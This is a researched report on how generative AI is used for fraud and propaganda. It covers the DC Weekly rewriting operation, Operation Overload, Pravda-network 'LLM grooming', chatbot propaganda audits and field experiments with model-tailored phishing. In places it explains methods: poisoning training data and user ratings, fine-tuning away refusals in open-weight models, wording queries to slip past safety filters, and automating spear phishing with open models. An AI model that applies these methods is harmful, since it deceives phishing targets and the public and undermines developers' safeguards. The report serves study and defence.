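# Malicious use of generative AI: harmful content in volume, tuned by human feedback and tailored to individuals

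## What attackers gain from generative models: volume, feedback and tailoring

Malicious use of generative AI means deceiving, defrauding, manipulating or abusing other people with AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The attackers include fraudsters who write fake emails from banks, governments that run covert propaganda, and people who make sexual images of someone they know. All of this went on before AI, but generative models change how much one attacker can produce, how fast the attacker can improve it, and how well it fits the recipient.

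The division into volume, feedback and tailoring comes from *Gen-AI for User Safety* (Desai, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a survey written at Google. Most of the survey concerns the use of AI to protect people, but one short section sorts what attackers do into violations "at scale", "with feedback" and "with personalized content".

### The models

A generative model is a program that has learned patterns from many examples and can produce new items of the same kind. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, does this with text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word of a document, and each prediction leads to small adjustments in its internal numbers, called weights.

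*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps in building such a model. The developer first trains it on an enormous quantity of raw text, which is expensive and produces a model that can do many things passably. The developer then fine-tunes it, at far lower cost, by continuing the training on a small set of chosen examples to change its behaviour or teach it a particular skill.

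To fine-tune a language model, developers often ask people to judge a sample of its answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model can then score thousands of new answers that nobody has read, and the developers either keep the best ones or adjust the language model to produce more like them. Developers can also train the reward model to predict something other than helpfulness, such as clicks, and the language model will then get better at attracting clicks. Goldstein and colleagues expected that propagandists might train on click data, and that advertising firms, which have a commercial reason to try it, might work out the method for them.

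Where a model runs also matters. Most people use one through a company's website or programming interface, and the company can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this removes the provider's terms of service, its usage logs and any refusal rules it enforces on its own servers. Some refusals are trained into the model and remain after download, but fairly light fine-tuning can weaken or remove those too, and capable models now run on consumer hardware.

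### The survey's three headings

On volume, Desai and colleagues note that sending messages was already cheap. Fraudsters lacked staff who could hold an intelligent conversation with every target who wrote back. A language model can take over much of that work. It can also fill fake news sites and blogs, and write in languages the attacker does not speak.

Attackers could use feedback from past attempts to improve the next ones. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries something, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Attackers have an advantage here because they hold records of their own earlier attacks, which security researchers often cannot get.

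The survey's example, the CAPTCHA solver, comes from *Using Generative Adversarial Networks to Break and Protect Text Captchas* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2020). A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, often a row of distorted letters, that websites use to keep automated programs out. Earlier solvers had needed thousands and sometimes millions of images that people had labelled by hand with the right answers. Ye and colleagues used about 500. They trained a generative model on these to produce imitation puzzles, whose answers they knew because their own program had picked the letters. They then trained a solver on the imitations and fine-tuned it on the real puzzles. By the field's usual standard, it broke all 33 puzzle designs they tried, 11 of which were used on 32 of the 50 most popular websites.

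The solver is an odd example of feedback, because the people involved typed out letters and were not reacting to an attack. Ye and colleagues also reduced the number of people needed. A solver that learned from a website accepting or rejecting its answers would have fitted the heading better.

The third heading, personalised content, covers what this report calls tailoring, which means changing a message to fit what the attacker knows about one person. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click, log in or pay, and spear phishing tailors those messages to one recipient. A model that can take in long documents can go through everything available about a target and write a matching email, website or phone script. Desai and colleagues give pretexting as a more elaborate case, where the attacker does what used to take a great deal of work and builds a false story around true facts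 about the target.

The survey has two further headings, one for campaigns that shift what large numbers of people believe and one for attacks on the models' own safeguards. The categories overlap, and messages tailored to each user also appear under "scale". A larger limitation is that the survey offers a classification but no measurements. It cites other people's work, includes no experiments on attackers or targets, and gives no figure for how much more an attacker earns with a model than without one. Evidence for whether each of the three gains is real, and how large it is, has to come from other sources.

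### Two meanings of human feedback

In their conclusion, Desai and colleagues refer to violations "with human feedback", a phrase that already has a quite different use in AI. Who can do anything about the violations depends on which meaning applies.

One kind of feedback, target feedback, is what an attacker learns from how recipients respond, such as whether they click, reply, pay, change their minds or ignore the message. The attacker notes what worked and changes the next version, with or without machine learning. Covert propagandists did this before language models existed. Goldstein and colleagues describe operators who test material on one platform before spreading it to others, and expect generative models to let operators run such tests on a larger scale.

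The other kind of feedback is user ratings, the thumbs up or down that people give a chatbot's answers. The developer may use these for training, typically through a reward model. An attacker can pose as an ordinary user and submit false ratings, hoping to make the developer's next model worse in a way the attacker has chosen. The developer can inspect the ratings before using them, whereas with target feedback the attacker holds the record of what worked.

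Feedback from targets is probably more useful to a fraudster than to a propagandist, because a fraudster can see whether a payment arrives. A propagandist can usually count clicks and shares, but Goldstein and colleagues say these are poor measures of influence. They also note that intelligence agencies have a history of inflating the effect of their own campaigns. Payments are rare, though, so a fraudster also has to rely on replies and clicks. If one message in a thousand brings in money, it takes many thousands of messages to tell a good script from a slightly better one by payments alone.

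### Reach against tailoring

Before generative models, an attacker had to choose between reaching many people and writing something that suited each of them. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, used this choice to explain why only a small fraction of the close to two billion people online seemed to come to harm in any year, even though many neglected basic security. In Herley's account, a bulk attack costs almost the same whether it goes to a thousand people or a million, while the cost of an attack that needs work on each target grows in proportion to the number of targets.

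In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley gives the condition that any attack for money has to meet if it is to continue: the average gain, counted over every attempt including the failures, must exceed the cost. For a single message that comes to:

**expected profit per message = probability of success × gain − cost**

The figures below are invented round numbers, chosen to show how the formula behaves. A success brings in $200 in each case.

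| Message | Chance of success | Chance × gain | Cost of writing | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | 1 in 1,000 | $0.20 | almost nothing | about $0.20 |
| Tailored by a person | 1 in 100 | $2.00 | $5.00 | −$3.00 |
| Tailored by a model | 1 in 100 | $2.00 | $0.05 | $1.95 |

The tailored message succeeds ten times as often but still loses money if someone has to be paid $5 to write it. If it costs five cents, it earns nearly ten times as much as the bulk message. Five cents is a realistic order of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues quote a 2026 price of $2.50 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for text sent to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At that price, the model can read 10,000 tokens about a person, or about fifteen pages, for two and a half cents, plus the charge for writing a short email. The success rates in the table are less certain than the costs. *A Large-Scale Study of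 Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) has since tested model-written spear phishing in an experiment with 7,700 participants.

Under the same formula, an attacker breaks even when the gain from a successful attack equals the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. With the invented numbers, that is $500 for a message a person writes and $5 for one a model writes. Herley had argued that attackers who put work into each target must look for people of well above average value, and that such people are scarce. Fewer than 2% of Americans, by his account, have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up. Everyone else was protected because attacking them wasn't worth the effort, and a $5 threshold removes most of that protection.

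Cheaper attempts also make it easier to find likely victims. Suppose that only one person in 10,000 would fall for a fraud. At $5 an attempt and $200 a success, the attacker needs one success in 40 attempts to break even, so must find a visible trait about 250 times more common among likely victims than among everyone else. Herley doubts that many attackers can do this, and compares the task to medical screening, where decades of work have produced far less selective tests. At five cents an attempt, the attacker needs only one success in 4,000, and the trait need only be two and a half times more common, so being over seventy might be enough.

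There are two reasons to discount this arithmetic. First, Herley's cost includes every step until the thief safely has the money, and writing is only part of that. Banks can reverse most transfers once someone discovers the fraud, so thieves who steal bank passwords depend on "money mules", who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form nobody can recall. Herley thinks the supply of mules, not passwords, limits this kind of theft, and a language model does little directly to increase that supply. Second, the success rate would not stay at one in 100 if everybody received several tailored messages a day.

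However, another limit on bulk attacks, the risk of detection, has weakened. Herley points out that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss, so it alerts defenders. Investigators have often uncovered propaganda networks because many accounts posted identical text, but a model can word every post differently.

### Early predictions

Researchers expected much of this. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote that automation would ease the trade-off between an attack's scale and its effectiveness, citing spear phishing as an example. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani and colleagues (2021) predicted cheap, well-made and personalised content for harmful purposes. Goldstein and colleagues (2023) made the same prediction about propaganda.

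One premise of the 2021 report's argument for releasing models has held up less well. The report reasoned that groups able to carry out large-scale disinformation or targeted phishing could probably build a similar model themselves, so release would mainly help people with fewer resources, who might use it for spam, fake reviews or cheating in tests. It judged that the benefits to research outweighed those harms. But targeted phishing needed a well-resourced group largely because it needed labour, and someone with a downloaded model and a list of names no longer needs much of it.

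Propaganda needs a different calculation, because a propagandist usually has nothing to sell and there is no gain to enter in the formula. Goldstein and colleagues compare costs instead. In one arrangement people write every post. In the other a model drafts the posts and people read them, keeping the usable ones. If running the model costs next to nothing, the second arrangement is cheaper whenever

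**posts a person can review per hour ÷ posts a person can write per hour > 1 ÷ share of drafts that are usable**

If one in five of a model's drafts is usable, the model saves money when a person can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. Researchers considered this condition easy to meet with the models of 2023. Today's models write far better, and as the usable share approaches 100%, the model saves money as long as reading a post is faster than writing one. An operator who only wants to cause confusion, and doesn't mind some nonsense among the posts, can skip reading the drafts.

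## A Russian propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

DC Weekly was a website that posed as a Washington news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation, a coordinated effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. In September 2023 its operators stopped copying other outlets' articles and began rewriting them with a language model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's output before and after the change, using an archive of almost all its articles that researchers at Clemson University had collected. Such comparisons are rare because outsiders seldom learn when a propagandist started using AI.

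### How the site worked

DC Weekly was used for narrative laundering, which *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes as passing a false story through a series of outlets until readers can no longer tell where it came from. One story alleged that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. It began on 30 September 2023 with a YouTube video in which a supposed former Cartier intern showed a receipt. Within days several African news sites carried the story, one of them alongside its sponsored content. DC Weekly published a version on 3 October, and Russian media and pro-Russian accounts spread the story further. Users on X posted it in English more than 20,000 times. An Italian news site, Open, then showed that the supposed intern was a student and salon manager living in St Petersburg.

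Linvill and Warren count twelve fabrications of this kind on the site between August and December 2023. The operators surrounded these fabrications with ordinary news, because a page that carried nothing else would have looked suspicious. By mid-November the site had run over 40,000 stories under the names of 17 journalists, none of whom appears to exist.

Until September 2023 the operators got this filler by copying articles word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. They replaced the source's name with their own, so a few articles introduced The Gateway Pundit's founder, Jim Hoft, as the founder of DC Weekly.

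On 20 September a different kind of article appeared. The new ones ran to about 200 words, and searches for their sentences found no match elsewhere. However, their facts and pictures matched stories that Fox News had published the same day. One of that day's articles ended with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. (Wack and colleagues give the 23rd in one place, but their analysis uses the 20th.)

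Linvill and Warren estimate that fewer than 1% of the new articles included part of the model's instructions, which it had repeated in its output. These instructions show that the operators used the model to rewrite articles without naming the original network or author. They also had it take a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and favour Republicans over Democrats. The model also scored source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

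The slant did not always suit the subject. A weather report about Hurricane Lee became an attack on Fox's "exploitative coverage" of the storm, and dozens of stories about the war between Israel and Hamas criticized big corporations and drug companies. At least one article included a note generated by the model saying that it had ignored the instruction to be biased. Anyone reading the drafts would have caught these problems, so the operators probably did not use a human reviewer, as Goldstein and colleagues had assumed in their cost comparison.

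### Output and range of topics

Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch to AI. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, for reasons that outsiders do not know, so the researchers used the busier period before the drop as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the AI's effect. Their figure is consistent with Linvill and Warren's rougher count of about 400 articles a week in the copying period and over 100 a day afterwards.

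Wack and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the operators changed other things at the same time, such as their budget or staff. Cheaper writing cannot by itself explain the rise, because copying an article is even cheaper than paying a model to rewrite it. More likely, the operators had been short of suitable material. Their partisan sources published a limited number of articles on a limited range of subjects. Fox News and other mainstream outlets offered far more, but without the slant the operators wanted, and readers might have recognised a straight copy. A model could disguise and slant any article, which would have ended the shortage.

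To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. They settled on 28 topics. For each article they then calculated the entropy of its topic shares:

**H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ**

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of zero. With natural logarithms, an article spread evenly over all 28 topics would score about 3.3. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. For an article on only two topics, that is roughly equivalent to the minor topic's share growing from a twelfth to a sixth. The paper describes the new average as "almost twice" the old one, but it is about 1.55 times the old one.

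This is a weaker measure of range than it seems, because the researchers calculated entropy for each article and then averaged the results. A site that ran 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero despite its wide range, while a site that published the same half-war, half-economy article every day would score 0.69. The increase therefore shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site covered more of them.

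The site's mix of subjects changed between June and October 2023. The researchers used a classifier to score articles from both months between 0 and 1 for how clearly they fitted a description. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The war in Gaza began in October, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. It is impossible to tell whether the operators wanted more crime stories or simply got them by taking so much from Fox News.

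### Persuasiveness

To test whether rewriting by machine had made the articles less convincing, Wack and colleagues showed American adults ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. The analysis included 880 participants, who rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The copied articles did slightly better than the rewritten ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the site's credibility hardly differed. With only 20 articles, all on one subject, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness. Still, the comparison was a demanding one, because people at established partisan outlets had written the earlier articles. GPT-3 was also far weaker than the models propagandists can use today.

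However, the survey participants had agreed to read an article. On the open web, people first have to find DC Weekly and click on a story, and neither the output figures nor the survey measures how many did.

### Whether volume matters

Sceptics argue that propaganda is limited by readers' attention rather than the supply of text, so an operator who triples the number of articles does not triple the number of readers. DC Weekly's record supports them. The stories that spread were the dozen fabrications, which depended on actors, placements in foreign news sites and sympathetic accounts with large followings. The thousands of rewritten Fox News stories served to make the site look like a real news outlet.

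The best evidence for the sceptics comes from the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg organisation that posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 US election. It produced plenty of content, with a team of 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025).

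Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, examined who could have seen the agency's tweets. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and collected the posts of every account those users followed. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month before the election, the average user's timeline held about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans, and so were already likely to support Donald Trump, were exposed the most.

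Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between people's exposure and changes in their opinions or votes. They estimated the effect on support for Trump at −0.18 percentage points, with a range from −1.15 to +0.78.

The study reports several limitations. It counts tweets that could have appeared in a user's timeline, whether or not the user saw them. Exposure was not random, so hidden differences between users could mask an effect. The study also leaves out Facebook and the hacking of campaign emails. The agency may have had its largest effect indirectly, by convincing Americans that foreigners had swung the election.

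Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, accept the finding but attribute it to the limits of an operation run by people, who are expensive, slow, and able to test only so many versions of a message. AI swarms, in which many AI-run personas coordinate and adapt with little supervision, might escape those limits. This forecast depends more on adaptation than on volume, since sending the same 1% of users ten times as many posts would probably achieve little.

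Volume could also work by making an opinion look popular. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, with 1,200 people and two real campaigns, one about a stolen US election and one about a planned pandemic. Some participants saw the same false message posted repeatedly in identical words, some saw versions that ChatGPT had reworded, and a control group saw other posts. Compared with the control group, those who saw the reworded posts thought that more people accepted the campaign's story, but overall they did not believe it significantly more themselves. On most measures, the reworded posts did not clearly outperform the identical ones. Their clearest advantage was in willingness to share. People said they were less willing to share the identical posts than the control posts, and the drop was much smaller for the reworded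 posts.

When sites are cheap to produce, operators also lose less when one is exposed. After the BBC and Clemson identified DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators quickly set up similar sites. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, described a network it calls CopyCop that rewrote articles from Fox News, Al Jazeera and French outlets in the same way, and also left instructions in the published text. Researchers later linked the operation to models built on Llama 3, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin's trolls return with AI-powered media fakes*. Llama 3 is open-weight, so no provider could cut off the operators' access.

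### Operation Overload

A more recent Russian campaign, Operation Overload (also known as Matryoshka), uses volume for a different purpose. It makes fake videos and images with the logos of real media organisations, posts them on social media, and then emails journalists and fact-checkers to ask whether they are genuine. Each additional fake can take up some of the fact-checkers' limited time, even if no member of the public believes it.

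*Operation Overload*, a report by the Finnish company CheckFirst and the non-profit Reset Tech, describes fake content that has used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions since September 2024. According to Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, the report counted 230 pieces between July 2023 and June 2024 and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, a rise from about 19 a month to about 65. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367, and most of the later ones were made with AI. One used a cloned voice to make a French academic appear to urge Germans to riot, over footage in which she had been talking about a science prize.

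The researchers attribute the growth to AI tools that anyone can use online. Their evidence is weaker than that of Wack and colleagues, because they have no date for the switch to AI and their totals include only what they found. But the pattern is common. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a review of several influence operations that use AI, concludes that they now produce more content, and faster, but that the quality remains low.

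Few real people seem to have engaged with the result. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, reviewed accounts on three platforms in the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed over 90%. The remaining posts drew little genuine engagement. Gilbert reports three million views for the campaign's first 13 TikTok accounts, but ISD found TikTok accounts with more likes than views, which is usually a sign of bots.

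One video among the 135 pieces that ISD (2025) identified from the first quarter was a large exception. It falsely claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities' trips to Ukraine. Accounts unconnected to the campaign reposted it, and it reached millions of people. "If one out of 100 videos gets traction, that's a win," an ISD manager told the *Washington Post*.

This makes a stronger case for volume than the averages do. If success is rare and hard to predict, tripling the number of attempts should roughly triple the successes, as long as each attempt has the same chance. The removal rates suggest that this chance may fall, because platforms got better at recognising the campaign as it grew. The operators have continued anyway, and *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) describes a new round since June 2026 aimed at state elections in Germany.

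### Text aimed at machines

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so it needs little original writing. Hardly anyone visits the sites, and The Decoder cites traffic data that put one of them below 1,000 visitors a day. Several groups of researchers have concluded that the articles are meant for the programs that collect web pages for AI companies and search engines, rather than for people, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

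Such text can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. A chatbot with web search may find a Pravda page while answering a question, in which case its developer can block the site. The page may also end up in a new model's training data, and removing its influence after training is much harder.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had worded some to get past safety filters, and had counted answers as repeating a claim even when they identified it as disinformation. They ran their own test with some of the same questions. In 2026 the think tank Demos ran an audit using claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, as InternetUA's *ШІ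 відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports, and GDI's audit, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), concentrated on subjects that mainstream news had barely covered.

| Audit | What it tested | Answers repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, ten chatbots | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 questions, four chatbots, 416 answers | 5% |
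| Demos, July 2026 | Five models, 3,000 answers | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Little-covered subjects, two models, 128 answers each | about 70% |

The rates differ so much largely because the tests used different questions. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers cited a Pravda site, almost all in response to narrow questions about details that only Pravda had covered. The researchers call such gaps "data voids" and conclude that missing information explains the citations more than manipulation does. GDI deliberately chose subjects with such gaps, and its count includes contested claims as well as false ones.

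The best evidence on more ordinary questions is reassuring. In December 2026, Greene and Shapiro reported in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* on a much larger automated audit, which found that leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda far less often than earlier work had suggested, particularly in response to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

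Alyukov and colleagues overstate the contrast between data voids and manipulation. If a propagandist publishes the only article on an invented scandal and a chatbot cites it, the manipulation has worked. Their results do count against the stronger claim that sheer quantity of text can change a chatbot's answers on subjects that reliable outlets cover well.

Less is known about training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of an archive that adds about two billion items with each release. DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned similar propaganda by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening of an article and letting it continue. The model's training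 data ended in December 2023, too early for most Pravda articles, so DFRLab used older material. The model completed an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, but it could not do the same for another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Having many pages in the archive evidently does not guarantee that a model will learn their text, perhaps because developers filter out duplicates and poor-quality pages.

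Russian operators seem to think the effort worthwhile. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, describe plans leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The agency planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence both people and chatbots. One project for Germany was to include about 200,000 web pages, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). These are only plans, and a contractor has reason to overpromise to its client, but at least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. If data voids are the weak point, 200,000 pages on separate obscure subjects would be more useful to the agency than 200,000 copies of one story, and a language model can write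 them cheaply.

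## Personalised phishing emails: a field experiment and what defenders see in real attacks

Unlike a propaganda site, which shows every visitor the same page, a phishing email can mention its recipient's job, colleagues or interests. Under Herley's formula, such tailoring is worthwhile only if it makes people more likely to respond, however little effort it takes. Czybik and colleagues measured this effect by sending phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university, and presented their results at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

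### The experiment

The university, TU Braunschweig, already ran phishing drills for its staff, and the researchers ran their experiment as part of one. Like a real attacker, they started from a list of email addresses. Web searches found public information linked to 4,010 of the addresses and nothing on the other 3,731.

Most people with public information received an email that language models had tailored to them. Software gathered the search results, one model condensed them into a profile, and another chose a suitable sender from a list of invented senders and wrote the message. Many emails were conference invitations or proposals to work together. The researchers used only open-weight models that could run on a single graphics card, because a careful attacker would avoid commercial services that log requests. They read every email before sending it and removed four as inappropriate.

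For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote tailored emails to 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing each email. About 2,170 employees received a generic password email, modelled on one from the university's earlier drills. A similar number received a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o, with the same text for everyone.

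A week before the first emails, all employees learned that a drill was coming, but not exactly when. Anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining the exercise.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
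| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9%. The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other rates in the table are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it would be 10.4%. The 24.2% is based on only 24 clicks on emails written by one person, so that writer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

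The model's generic email did no better than the human one. At this university, at least, fluent machine writing gained nothing by itself.

### How much tailoring added

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation raised click rates 2.74-fold, but they do not explain how they calculated this. The figure matches their detailed results only if emails tailored by a person are included. Of the 3,276 tailored emails delivered, 354 (10.8%) led to a click, compared with 144 of 3,653 generic ones (3.9%). Without the human-written emails, the ratio is about 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives 2.4, which matches 10.0% divided by the 4.1% click rate for the human-written generic email.

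A larger problem is that most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who clicked less whichever email they received. Some of their addresses may belong to staff who have left or rarely read their work email. To check for such differences, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people with public information. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 (5.9%) led to a click.

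The model's tailored emails did about 1.8 times as well as those sent to that group (margin of error roughly 1.2 to 2.5). This is the fairest comparison, because people in both groups had public information and were randomly assigned the kind of email they received. The paper claims the 2.74-fold increase specifically "for users with public information", but its own data for those users point to a smaller increase.

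Tailoring alone may not explain even the 1.8. The generic emails were about a password and a survey, while the tailored ones offered conferences and collaborations, so part of the gain could come from a more attractive subject. The researchers did not send everybody the same conference invitation to check this. Staff had also seen password emails in earlier drills. Two such drills in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other staff, both higher than the generic rate in the experiment.

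### Which recipients clicked most

The researchers divided the people who received model-tailored emails into three roughly equal groups by the length of the profile the model had written about each person. They expected longer profiles to produce more convincing emails.

| Profile | Clicked on model-tailored email | Clicked on generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
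| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

The people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest, and tailoring made almost no difference to them. (The generic rates combine both generic emails and rest on only 10 to 12 clicks each, so the ratios are rough.)

Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models handled large amounts of information badly. In their account, a model given only a few facts repeated them and kept the email close to what the recipient did, while a model given many facts paraphrased them and drifted off the subject. Some of their measurements fit this, but the differences are small. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a shorter one, which is hardly enough to explain a halving of the click rate.

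Another possibility is that people with a large web presence, such as professors, receive so many unwanted conference invitations that they ignore them. General caution is a less likely explanation, because this group clicked on the generic emails about as often as the others. The researchers had no information on participants' age or position, so they could not test either idea.

The human writer used the same kind of public information and the same invented senders as the models, but got more than twice as many clicks per email. So the models' weakness was probably in choosing what to mention, not in finding information. This weakness may not last, because the models tested had at most 14 billion weights and were far less capable than today's best. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles.

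### The cost of a click

The researchers spent $20 on web searches and estimated that renting a graphics card for about 50 hours would cost $100. Dividing that $120 by the 4,010 emails they generated gives about three cents an email. Their introduction, however, mentions a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, which would be about 4.5 cents each. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Both figures are tiny, but neither includes the work of building the system.

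At three cents an email and a click rate of 10%, each click costs $0.30. Some of these people would have clicked on a generic email too, so the cost of each additional click is higher:

**$0.03 ÷ (0.100 − 0.039) ≈ $0.49**

With the fairer comparison group, the cost per click is about $0.66. For people with long profiles it is more than $3, although that estimate is very uncertain. The human writer needed seven minutes an email, or about 29 minutes of skilled work for each click, which costs more than $14 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour.

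These results make tailoring look less lucrative than a tenfold increase in success would. Suppose again that one bulk email in 1,000 brings in $200, so the expected profit is $0.20 per email. If tailoring makes success 1.8 times as likely and costs $0.03 per email, the expected profit rises to $0.33. A fraudster with an unlimited supply of addresses might do as well by sending more bulk email. Tailoring is worth more to an attacker targeting a particular organisation, where the number of addresses is limited and one stolen account may be enough.

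### Limits of the experiment

The experiment counted only clicks. The researchers did not ask for passwords, so they could not see how many people would have become suspicious at the next step or how many attacks a stronger login method would have stopped. But even if only one click in 100 led to a stolen account, each account would cost the attacker about $30.

All the participants worked at one university, which trained its staff to recognise phishing and had warned them about the drill. Czybik and colleagues therefore regard their click rates as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the rates, but every group received the warning, so it gives little reason to think that tailoring would have a larger advantage elsewhere. Emails about conferences also suit a university better than, say, a building firm.

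The researchers had arranged for the spam filter to let their emails through, which could have made the attack look more effective than it was. But when they ran the emails through the university's filter, it flagged only one of 3,949. They think a filter could have caught more once it learned the senders' names.

The result also says little about tailored propaganda, which has to change a person's mind and not just attract a click.

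### Earlier studies and imitation of a known sender

Czybik and colleagues list nine earlier studies of model-written phishing. Five tested generic messages on people. The largest, by Weinz and colleagues, had 36,699 participants and recorded click rates above 30% in some organisations, so rates from different workplaces are hardly comparable. The other four studies produced tailored emails but did not measure whether the intended recipients would click. In one, Hazell generated emails addressed to over 600 members of the UK Parliament for a few cents each but sent none of them.

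The list leaves out a small experiment that did test tailored emails on people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared four groups with 101 participants in total. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% when a person helped the model. Its preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), describes a tool that searched for information about each person, wrote the email and recorded whether it worked.

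The experiment had about 25 people in each group, too few to show that models and experts are equally good, but its results are hard to reconcile with a human advantage as large as the one in Braunschweig. The most likely reason for the difference is that Heiding and colleagues used the leading models of the time rather than small ones. In an earlier study by Heiding's group that used generic emails, GPT-4's emails had a click rate of at most 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails written by people who used psychological techniques.

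These emails were all tailored to the recipient, but Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) warn in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* that a model can also imitate the supposed sender. They rely on work by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, who fine-tuned small open-weight models on individual people's emails. About 75 emails were enough for a model to imitate someone's style well. Human judges rated more than half of the resulting emails as genuine, even though the researchers had primed the judges to be suspicious. Training took a few hours on a graphics card that cost about $1,200.

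Few people have 75 of their emails on the public web, so an attacker would usually need stolen ones. Iofinova and colleagues point out that ransomware gangs have published large collections of private correspondence. The researchers do not report any attack that used the method. Judging an email in a study is also different from receiving a request for money that seems to come from a friend.

### EvilTokens

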